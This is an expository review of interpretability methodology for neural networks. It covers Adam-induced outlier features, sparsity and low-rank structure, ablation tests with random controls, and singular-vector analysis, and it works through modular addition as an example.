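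The derivation above doesn't cover such models. Adam divides each entry of an update by a different number, which can turn a rank-one gradient into a full-rank update. The review *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the links between weight decay and low rank as established in idealised settings.

### Why Adam favours the coordinate axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. It then changes the weight by

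$$-\mu\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight whose gradient stays the same moves by about $\mu$ per step, whether the gradient is large or small (unless it is tiny compared with $\epsilon$). Scaling each weight separately is what makes Adam depend on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (2, 1). Ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, SGD moves the weights by (2, 1), while Adam moves them by (1, 1). In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.12, −0.71), so Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. SGD's step, converted back the same way, is still (2, 1).

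The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same test for a whole network. If someone rotates the parameter space, trains the network and reverses the rotation, SGD gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Muon rescales the update along its singular directions, so it does not single out individual entries as Adam does (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Theorists are still working out which property of Adam's updates matters most, but *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) suggests that it may be how close the updates are to orthogonal matrices.

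### Outlier features

Transformer layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In many language models, the same few coordinates of this vector are far larger than the others, whatever the text. An analyst might ask what these outlier features represent.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why large features line up with single coordinates. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it leaves the model's function essentially unchanged. Nothing in that function gives individual coordinates a special role, so a large feature should normally be spread across many of them.

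They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions. One coordinate of 30 alongside 999 coordinates of ±1 raises it to about 225. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

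Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Making the normalisation layers independent of the coordinates didn't remove them. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which counted against the idea that outliers help with rounding errors. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3 and the loss was essentially the same. They provisionally concluded that Adam was the most likely cause, but they had not trained a model with a different optimiser.

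Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *From Attention to Activation*, using GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the update back.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which averages only the squared gradients | 70.5 | 27.4 |
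| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so their perplexity isn't directly comparable. OrthoAdam is the better control because it took the same number of steps as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity. With OrthoAdam, the outliers disappeared.

The architecture also affects kurtosis. All five models in the table had two changes. One lets an attention head ignore every token, whereas normally its attention must add up to 1. The other gives each normalisation layer a single adjustable scale instead of one per coordinate. With OrthoAdam, undoing the first change raised kurtosis to 323, and undoing the second raised it to 381. In a longer GPT-2 run with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam cut kurtosis from 142 to 20 for most tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first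 token. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam made no difference without the change to attention.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that architecture and optimiser interact. In a model with 125 million parameters, they replaced AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. This cut kurtosis from 61 to 5 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. (Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so the values aren't comparable with those in the table.) In a model with 7 billion parameters, they kept AdamW but replaced the usual normalisation layers, which cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 with no loss of performance. Extreme outliers seem to arise only when the usual normalisation is combined with an optimiser that scales each weight separately.

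Raising Adam's $\epsilon$, which makes the scaling less uneven, also brought peak kurtosis under 10 in the 7-billion-parameter model. But it made training much slower, so comparing the models after equal numbers of steps would not be fair.

He and colleagues think outliers partly reflect the task. Kurtosis still rose slightly in their modified architecture, and it was similar in both architectures just before the output. This is weak evidence, because every model in these comparisons had the same kind of task, and other features of training could explain the remaining kurtosis. Changing the target would test the idea more directly.

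These experiments show that a transformer can predict text equally well without extreme outliers. A model that already has them may still depend on them, because its other weights developed alongside them.

### From outliers to singular values

Outlier features are patterns in activations, but they can also reflect properties of the weights. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) traces the largest activations in three image encoders to the singular values of the weight matrices that produced them. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, listed from least to most extensively trained.

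| Encoder (layer 5) | Largest singular value | Share of the largest activation from the top three singular directions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.06 | 14% |
| SigLIP | 4.86 | 89% |
| SigLIP2 | 10.8 | 95% |

In layer 9, the share was also low in CLIP but close to 100% in SigLIP2. In layer 1, it was below 10% in all three encoders. So the largest singular values, where Thamm and colleagues found most signs of learning, can also produce the outliers that Adam helps to create.

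Chavan and colleagues conclude that the outliers are artefacts of long training with AdamW. Their comparison between encoders supports this only weakly, because the encoders differ in more than training length and the comparison doesn't vary the optimiser. In a separate test, they fine-tuned an existing SigLIP2 model with Muon, and large outliers remained. Changing the optimiser late doesn't necessarily remove what earlier training left in the weights, so this control should start from fresh initial weights.

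A penalty on the largest singular values during fine-tuning did greatly reduce the outliers while maintaining accuracy, which suggests that these models don't need such large values.

### Sparsity imposed on purpose

Some training procedures guarantee the structure that researchers later study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the training code sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every AdamW step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training on random labels would give the same number of zeros, so only the nonzero weights can be evidence about the task. An L1 penalty also pushes weights towards zero whatever the targets are, but the number that stay nonzero can depend on the task.

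Counting the zeros can also make a model seem better understood than it is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that zero weights are trivially interpretable. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, an analyst could claim to have explained 99.9% of the weights before examining any. The useful figure is the share of nonzero weights that have a tested explanation, compared with the same share for a dense model.

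The researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The sparsity constraint probably explains much of the difference in size, but not what the circuits contain. For example, the circuit for closing a quotation uses one neuron to detect the opening quotation mark and another to distinguish single from double marks.

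Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed sparsity on activations instead of weights. Their study is a good model for this kind of control. They trained 35 small language models on the same children's stories, with the same random seed and order of examples, and varied only the number of neurons per layer and the number that could be active at once. They then scored the neurons' interpretability automatically, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

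| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse, with 8 active neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, with the same loss | 0.605 |

No single dense model matched the sparse one in both width and loss, so the study used one dense control matched on width and another matched on loss. Neither the extra neurons nor the level of performance can explain the difference in how readable the models' neurons were. All the models had the same task, so the difference came from the sparsity constraint. However, the study used only one seed, so how much the scores vary between training runs is unknown.

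### Whether a regulariser can expose the task's own structure

A structure can depend on weight decay and still reflect the task. Many sets of weights may fit the training data equally well. A regulariser can favour the simplest of them, but how simple that solution is depends on the targets.

This is easiest to see in a linear network, which multiplies its input by $L$ matrices in turn. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) explains that weight decay on these matrices is equivalent to a penalty on the singular values of their product,

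$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

With one matrix, the penalty is the sum of the squared singular values, so it is 2 for both (1, 1) and (√2, 0). With a product of two matrices, the penalty is the sum of the product's singular values, so it is 2 for (1, 1) but about 1.41 for (√2, 0), which has lower rank.

Now suppose that the product is a 2 by 2 matrix and the training data determine only three of its entries. Without decay, the fourth entry can take any value. With very weak decay, the best solution fits the three entries almost exactly and chooses the fourth to make the sum of the singular values as small as possible. For two different targets, this gives

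$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&?\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&?\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first solution has rank one and the second has rank two. For the second target, a fourth entry of 4 would also give rank one, but the singular values would then add up to 5 instead of 4. The decay is the same in both cases, so the difference in rank comes from the targets. But without decay, nothing would favour the rank-one solution for the first target.

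Removing the regulariser shows whether the structure depends on it, but not whether the structure also depends on the task. To test that, researchers have to change the targets as well, both with and without the regulariser.

Results from Galanti and colleagues fit the idea that regularisation exposes structure. They found that the singular values of each layer tended to split into a large group and a small group, and that the number in each group generally didn't depend on the batch size. The training procedure might control how far the small values shrink, while something else, possibly the task, sets the number of large ones. Galanti and colleagues didn't change the targets to test this.

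In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), networks trained on a regression dataset lost the noise component of their activations even without weight decay. But the weights aligned with the activations only at a decay strength of 0.001, not at 0.0001 or below. In these networks, decay seems to have made the weights show a simplification that was already forming in the activations.

The weight-sparse transformers provide a more direct test. One of their circuits decides how to close a list in Python code by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists wrongly, which it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they had learned a similar method and that sparsity only made it easier to find. However, this is only one circuit,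 from a few that the researchers chose because they looked simple.

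## Testing whether the network uses the structure

The controls so far mostly give evidence about where a structure came from. To find out whether the finished network depends on it, researchers have to edit the weights and measure performance again.

### Removing the structure and keeping only the structure

Suppose a weight matrix is $W=S+R$, where $S$ is the structure, such as the two strongest singular components, and $R$ is everything else. Replacing $W$ with $R$ removes the structure, so if the loss rises a lot, the network needed it. If the loss stays low when $S$ replaces $W$, the network can perform well with only the structure in this matrix.

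Neither loss means much without a comparison, because almost any large edit harms a network. The comparison uses random matrices $Q_1,\dots,Q_B$ with the same rank and norm as $S$, which an analyst can make by giving the singular values of $S$ to randomly chosen directions. If $L(\cdot)$ is the loss with a given matrix in place of $W$, the excess effects are

$$E_{\text{remove}}=L(W-S)-\frac1B\sum_{b}L(W-Q_b),\qquad E_{\text{keep}}=\frac1B\sum_{b}L(Q_b)-L(S).$$

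Both are large and positive for a structure that the network needs and that is sufficient by itself. The next table gives invented numbers for four structures in a ten-class classifier. The classifier's loss is 0.20 before any edit and would be 2.30 if it gave every class equal probability.

| Structure | Remove it | Remove random | Excess | Keep only it | Keep only random | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
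| A | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 2.05 |
| B | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 2.05 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 0.05 |

Structure A performs the matrix's function. B is necessary but has no useful effect without the rest of the matrix, perhaps because it carries out one of several steps. C could perform the function, but something else in the network can replace it. Removing structures would not, on its own, distinguish C from D, which shows no sign of use.

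A weakness of the random comparison is that subtracting $Q_b$ adds noise to $W$ instead of removing part of it. The alternative is to delete whatever $W$ does to a few randomly chosen input directions. This removes a part of $W$ with the same rank as $S$, but usually with a much smaller norm. No rank-$k$ part of a matrix has a larger norm than its $k$ strongest singular components, so if $S$ consists of those, nothing else in $W$ can match it on both rank and norm. It is safest to report both comparisons.

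### Class-selective neurons

Class-selective neurons attracted a lot of early interest, since they look like the places where a classifier recognises its classes. The usual measure is the selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 for dalmatians and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

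Selective neurons mattered less than they seemed to. Ranadive and colleagues recount that Morcos and colleagues (2018) found no relation, or a negative one, between neurons' selectivity and how well networks handled new images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, which hardly reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it.

Ranadive and colleagues ran the removal test on ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They switched off neurons one after another, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from switching them off in random order. Random order did more damage in the early and intermediate layers, but less in the last group of layers.

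The random neurons matched the selective ones in number but not in activity, which could account for some of the gap. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a neuron that is active for only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, even if accuracy on that class falls to zero. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing selective neurons could reduce accuracy on particular classes while gains on others hid the loss in overall accuracy. Checking accuracy class by class would reveal such losses.

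Ranadive and colleagues repeated their test throughout training to find out why these neurons form. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Removing selective neurons did more damage during those first epochs than later, though still less than removing random ones. When they strongly penalised selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start, the networks remained less accurate for the rest of training. If they waited at least one epoch before applying the same penalty, final accuracy was almost normal.

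They suggest that a network is close to linear at first, so later layers can rely on crude class signals from earlier ones. That is plausible, but strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the networks much worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but it could also mean that any strong disturbance in the first epoch does lasting harm. Either way, the selective neurons outside the last layers arise because of the classification task, and the finished network makes little use of most of them.

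### Reading singular vectors as lists of words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black claimed in a post on the Alignment Forum that the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable. They multiplied a singular vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns a language model's final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens often share a theme, as Manvi and Tajreen (2026) note in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*.

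A list of the words that score highest on a direction shows where the direction points, but not how often the model writes along it or whether later layers cancel what the model writes. Random directions have highest-scoring words too, and some of those lists may look coherent because related words have similar vectors.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) intervened on the directions, using a version of the keep-only test. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and trained a mask that gives each singular direction a number between 0 and 1. They trained it to reproduce the original model's predictions while keeping the sum of the mask values small. In most of the matrices, a direction with a mask value of 0 received its activity from an altered prompt, such as one with a different name.

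A small share of the directions was enough for two of the three tasks. With 9% of them, the model identified which of two people receives an object with 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. With 3%, it chose between "he" and "she" with 75% accuracy, compared with 77%. The third task was to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. The paper describes the impact of pruning on this task as minimal, but the pruned model had an exact-match score of only 0.33.

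One direction barely distinguishes "he" from "she", although its singular value of 22 and its top words, "herself", "her" and "hers", make it look like the model's main direction for "she". Its average activity is 0.755 when the right answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she", and its mask is almost zero. Another direction, with a singular value of only 9, averages −0.27 for "he" and 0.65 for "she", and the mask keeps it.

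The model may still need the larger direction, even though that direction's mask is near zero. Masking replaces the direction's activity on the original prompt with its activity on the altered prompt, and the two are nearly the same, so masking changes almost nothing. The model might rely on the direction for a constant push towards feminine words, for example to balance a push the other way. Setting the direction's activity to zero would test this.

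Ahmad and colleagues also swapped the activity of the pronoun directions between masculine and feminine prompts. At natural strength, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". They describe the flips as perfectly accurate, which is true only for amplified edits. At five times the natural strength, all predictions of both pronouns flipped. At twenty times, the average lead of "he" over "she" on masculine prompts went from 2.5 to −42, far outside the model's normal range. Such a strong edit shows that a direction can change the output, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

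### Comparisons with random directions

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a random comparison. It describes each singular vector in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder as a combination of a few concepts, such as "winter buds" or "ocean beach". A language model picked out the vectors related to backgrounds. The researchers then deleted these vectors and tested the encoder on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show birds in the wrong habitat.

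| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove background vectors | 82.7% | 70.6% |
| Remove as many random vectors (average of 5 runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |

The random vectors match the background vectors in number but not in norm. This mismatch matters less than usual because removing the background vectors improved accuracy, and a difference in norm would be much more likely to reduce it. So the encoder used these directions, but they made it less accurate on these images. Removing them might lower accuracy on images where the background is informative, so a claim that the encoder uses them needs to specify the task.

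Gentile and colleagues' other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling the vectors to suit a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage points on three datasets, while random rescaling lowered it slightly. Suppressing the vectors linked to nudity and violence hardly changed how often unsafe text queries retrieved the safe image (29.3% before, 29.5% after). This result gives no evidence that the encoder uses those vectors, although their descriptions may have been right and the encoder may have had other ways to represent the same content.

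Manvi and Tajreen cut the matrices of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns and took singular vectors from each block. They compared these with random directions by measuring how much of a layer's output lies along each direction. A lot of the output can lie along a direction that doesn't affect any prediction, so they also needed to compare the effects on the loss, which they didn't do.

The causal test adds a direction to the activations and checks whether the tokens that gain most are the ones the unembedding would predict. It has no random baseline, and a rank correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass. The correlation reached 0.91 in the final layer, but only a normalisation step and the unembedding come after that layer, so a random direction added there would almost certainly score about as high.

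| Study | Test | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Keep 3 to 9% of directions | Yes; the selected directions reportedly did much better, but the main text gives no figures |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the activity of pronoun directions | None among the four experiments they describe |
| Gentile and colleagues | Remove background vectors | Yes, matched on number |
| Manvi and Tajreen | Measure the share of a layer's output | Yes, matched on number |
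| Manvi and Tajreen | Add a direction and observe the predictions | None |

As with shuffled copies, the random directions need the same search as the real ones, so a fair test compares a trained mask with a mask trained on random directions.

### Ablations chosen to break the network

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can't have more of them than its rank. A network's real mechanisms may not obey either rule. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, drop both restrictions and learn the pieces from the network's behaviour. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each matrix as

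$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta,$$

where each $u_cv_c^\top$ is a rank-one subcomponent and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small.

A second network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If $g_c=1$, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. If $g_c=0$, it should be possible to set it to any strength between 0 and 1 without changing the model's predictions. In general, the permitted strengths run from $g_c$ to 1, and the edited matrix is

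$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le1.$$

Training pushes the importance values down while keeping the edited model's predictions close to the original's. The subcomponents are tested at random permitted strengths and at adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects to be as damaging as possible. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to split up pieces that combine several jobs.

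The ordinary keep-only test sets all the supposedly unimportant pieces to zero at once, so it can miss pieces whose effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they look unimportant, but removing only one shifts it by 3. An adversary would find that edit, so a method tested against one has to count both pieces as important.

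### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all its matrices except the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

The next table gives the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder $\Delta$ left out. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

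| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping about 2% of the subcomponents in use at each token therefore raises the loss by only 0.23, which is impressive for a keep-only test on nearly a whole model. But this small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in ability, since the original model reached the same loss after 12% of its training (last column).

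The decomposition is also far from meeting its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far an adversary could push the model's predictions from the original ones by changing only the strengths that should not matter. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The researchers say the decomposition is clearly not robust to 160 steps or more, though they argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. They also aren't confident that their penalties are the best choice, and in some decompositions a single subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

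In a case study of attention to the previous token, they removed query subcomponents in the second layer one at a time, and only one removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. That subcomponent also has the largest norm in its matrix, so removing it was a larger edit than the other removals. But it is hard to see why size alone would affect recent tokens in particular. The subcomponent's weights also interact with those of a key subcomponent in the way that attention to recent tokens requires.

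The paper's table of contents lists no experiment that decomposes an untrained network. The researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. This suggests that the number available doesn't determine the result, but it doesn't show that the result depends on what the model learned.

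An untrained network could be a misleading control because a language model with ordinary initial weights gives nearly the same probability to every token. Removing its subcomponents would barely change its predictions, so the method could mark almost all of them as unimportant and still appear to do very well. Random weights with the same scale as the trained ones, which Heap and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders, would probably be a fairer comparison. The divergence should also be reported relative to the divergence from removing every subcomponent.

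In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the method on single matrices from larger models. For a chosen feature in a matrix's output, they removed the subcomponents that seemed to affect it most. They divided the change in that feature by the change in other features, then compared this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random subcomponents.

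| Model | Targeting relative to random removal | Interpretability score (chance is 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 0.22 |

A value of 1 in the middle column means that the chosen subcomponents did no better than random ones. Cao and colleagues' method scored between 2.7 and 6.7. They were testing Bushnaq and colleagues' method as a rival to their own, and they applied it to one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model together. The rival method's scores may therefore understate what it can do, but they are a good reason not to assume that its success on the 67-million-parameter model would hold for larger models.

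### When redundancy hides use

A removal test can miss a mechanism the network always uses if another mechanism can take over. Suppose two parts of a network each add 5 to the score of the right answer, which needs a lead of 3 to win. Removing either part leaves a lead of 5 and causes no errors, so each part looks useless when tested separately. Removing both leaves no lead, and the network gets the answer wrong.

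If $D(A)$ is the rise in loss from removing part $A$, the interaction between two parts is

$$I(A,B)=D(A\text{ and }B)-D(A)-D(B).$$

For example, if removing two parts separately raises the loss by 0.02 and 0.03, and removing both raises it by 1.90, the interaction is 1.85. A large positive value suggests that the parts can substitute for each other. The interaction is negative when two parts cancel each other's effects. It is also negative when they are successive steps in one computation, because removing the second step doesn't raise the loss further once the first is gone.

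Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, because the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in the small language model form about 50 million pairs. Testing pairs could also miss a mechanism that has more than one backup. Removing whole groups requires fewer tests. Ranadive and colleagues cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who found that class selectivity could be beneficial when they removed neurons in groups, in contrast to the results for single neurons.

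The keep-only test can also reveal redundancy, as with structure C in the invented table, but adversarial ablation can miss it. If either of two backups is enough, the method can mark one as important and the other as unimportant, because the first preserves the predictions however the second is ablated. The penalty on importance favours this result. An importance of zero therefore means that the model can do without a subcomponent as long as the important ones stay in place, though the subcomponent may still contribute in normal operation.

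### When removal changes the scale

Removing a large component can also do damage even though no later layer uses the information in it. Transformers normalise activations before each layer, typically by dividing every number in the vector by the vector's root mean square. Suppose the vector is (10, 1, −1, 1), where the 10 is the same for every input and later layers ignore it. The root mean square is about 5.1, so the useful entries become ±0.2. If an analyst removes the 10, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and the useful entries become ±1.15, nearly six times the size the later weights were trained on. Removing outlier features could easily cause this error.

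The loss can rise sharply even if the network's answers stay the same. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always gives its preferred answer a logit 1 higher than the other's, and is right 73% of the time. It assigns its preferred answer a probability of 73%, and its average loss is 0.58. If the normalisation multiplies the logit difference by 5.9, the model makes the same choices with 99.7% confidence, and its loss rises to about 1.6. Reporting accuracy alongside loss would expose the problem in this case, but not when the change of scale also disrupts intermediate layers.

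Random components of equal norm don't fully control for this. Subtracting the structure makes the matrix smaller, while subtracting a random matrix usually makes it larger, so the two edits change the scale in opposite directions. There are better ways to hold the scale fixed:

- Replace the component's output with its average over many inputs, which keeps any constant part.
- Replace it with the output from a different input, as Ahmad and colleagues did.
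- Remove the component but keep dividing by the root mean square from the unedited run.

If the damage disappears under the last of these, the network depended on the component's size and not on any information in it. With a removal test alone, the network would have appeared to use the component. A developer deleting the component would still have to compensate for the change in scale.

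## Combining the controls: modular addition as a worked case

Modular addition is a good task for trying all the controls together, because researchers understand how small networks do it and each training run takes little compute. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is usually a prime, and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. Its trained weights often consist mostly of a few waves, which researchers find with a Fourier transform.

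### Adding numbers by adding angles

When $p=5$, each number $a$ can sit on a circle at an angle of $72a$ degrees. Then 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This matches modular addition, since 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

A network can do the same with sines and cosines. Let $w=2\pi k/p$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, and later layers combine them:

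$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb,$$
$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

The last line gives a score to every candidate answer $c$, and the correct remainder gets the highest score. For 3 + 4 with $p=5$, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
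| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency would be enough here, but adding them widens the gap between the right answer and the rest. This matters more with larger moduli. If $p=113$ and $k=14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, barely less than the right answer does. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum of the two waves rules it out.

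### Five frequencies in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer had embeddings of length 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for 40,000 epochs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. It soon fitted all its training pairs but failed on unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, a delay that researchers call grokking.

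The trained embeddings had substantial strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix from neurons to outputs was very close to rank ten, with a sine and a cosine direction for each of those five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

The network also depended on these frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed all other frequencies from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Removing any one of the other frequencies did not raise the loss. These removals aren't matched on norm, because the other frequencies were much weaker to begin with, but the 70% fall in loss is convincing without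 this comparison.

The five key frequencies define two measures of progress during training. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only a constant and the waves of $a+b$ at the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the outputs.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
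| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

At first the network memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. It then relied increasingly on those frequencies, although its test performance did not reflect this. Test performance improved suddenly at the end, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

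*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The five frequencies are therefore the ones the trained network ended up using. Computing the same curves for five frequencies it did not end up using would show how much of the early change was specific to the original five.

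### The same circles in different algorithms

Circular embeddings don't show which algorithm a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock, and reports that very similar transformers often use another, the Pizza. Which of the two a network learns changes sharply with its width and the strength of its attention.

The Clock multiplies waves of $a$ by waves of $b$, whereas the Pizza starts by adding them:

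$$\cos wa+\cos wb=2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side contains the sum $a+b$, but also a factor that depends on $a-b$ and is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two-layer networks with $p=23$ and 512 neurons. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The paper also proves that an idealised version of this network gives the right answer the highest score and gives a smaller boost to two wrong answers, the remainders of $2a$ and $2b$ modulo $p$. The task does not fix the number of frequencies, since one network used five and another used the full set.

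Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about its remainders. At any level, periodic weights alone aren't enough to support a claim about the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) makes this point and looks for the products of waves that the addition formulas require.

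### Why the order must come from the targets

Each number enters these networks as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that number's position. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 90. If the training pairs are also a uniform random sample, the inputs don't put the numbers in any order, so the circular order has to come from the targets.

A simple test would be to rename the numbers. With $p=5$, an experimenter could swap the names 1 and 2 throughout the data, so that 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 2 + 2 = 1. A network trained on this data should place the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 2, 1, 3, 4. A Fourier transform in the usual order would no longer find a clean wave, but one in the new order would.

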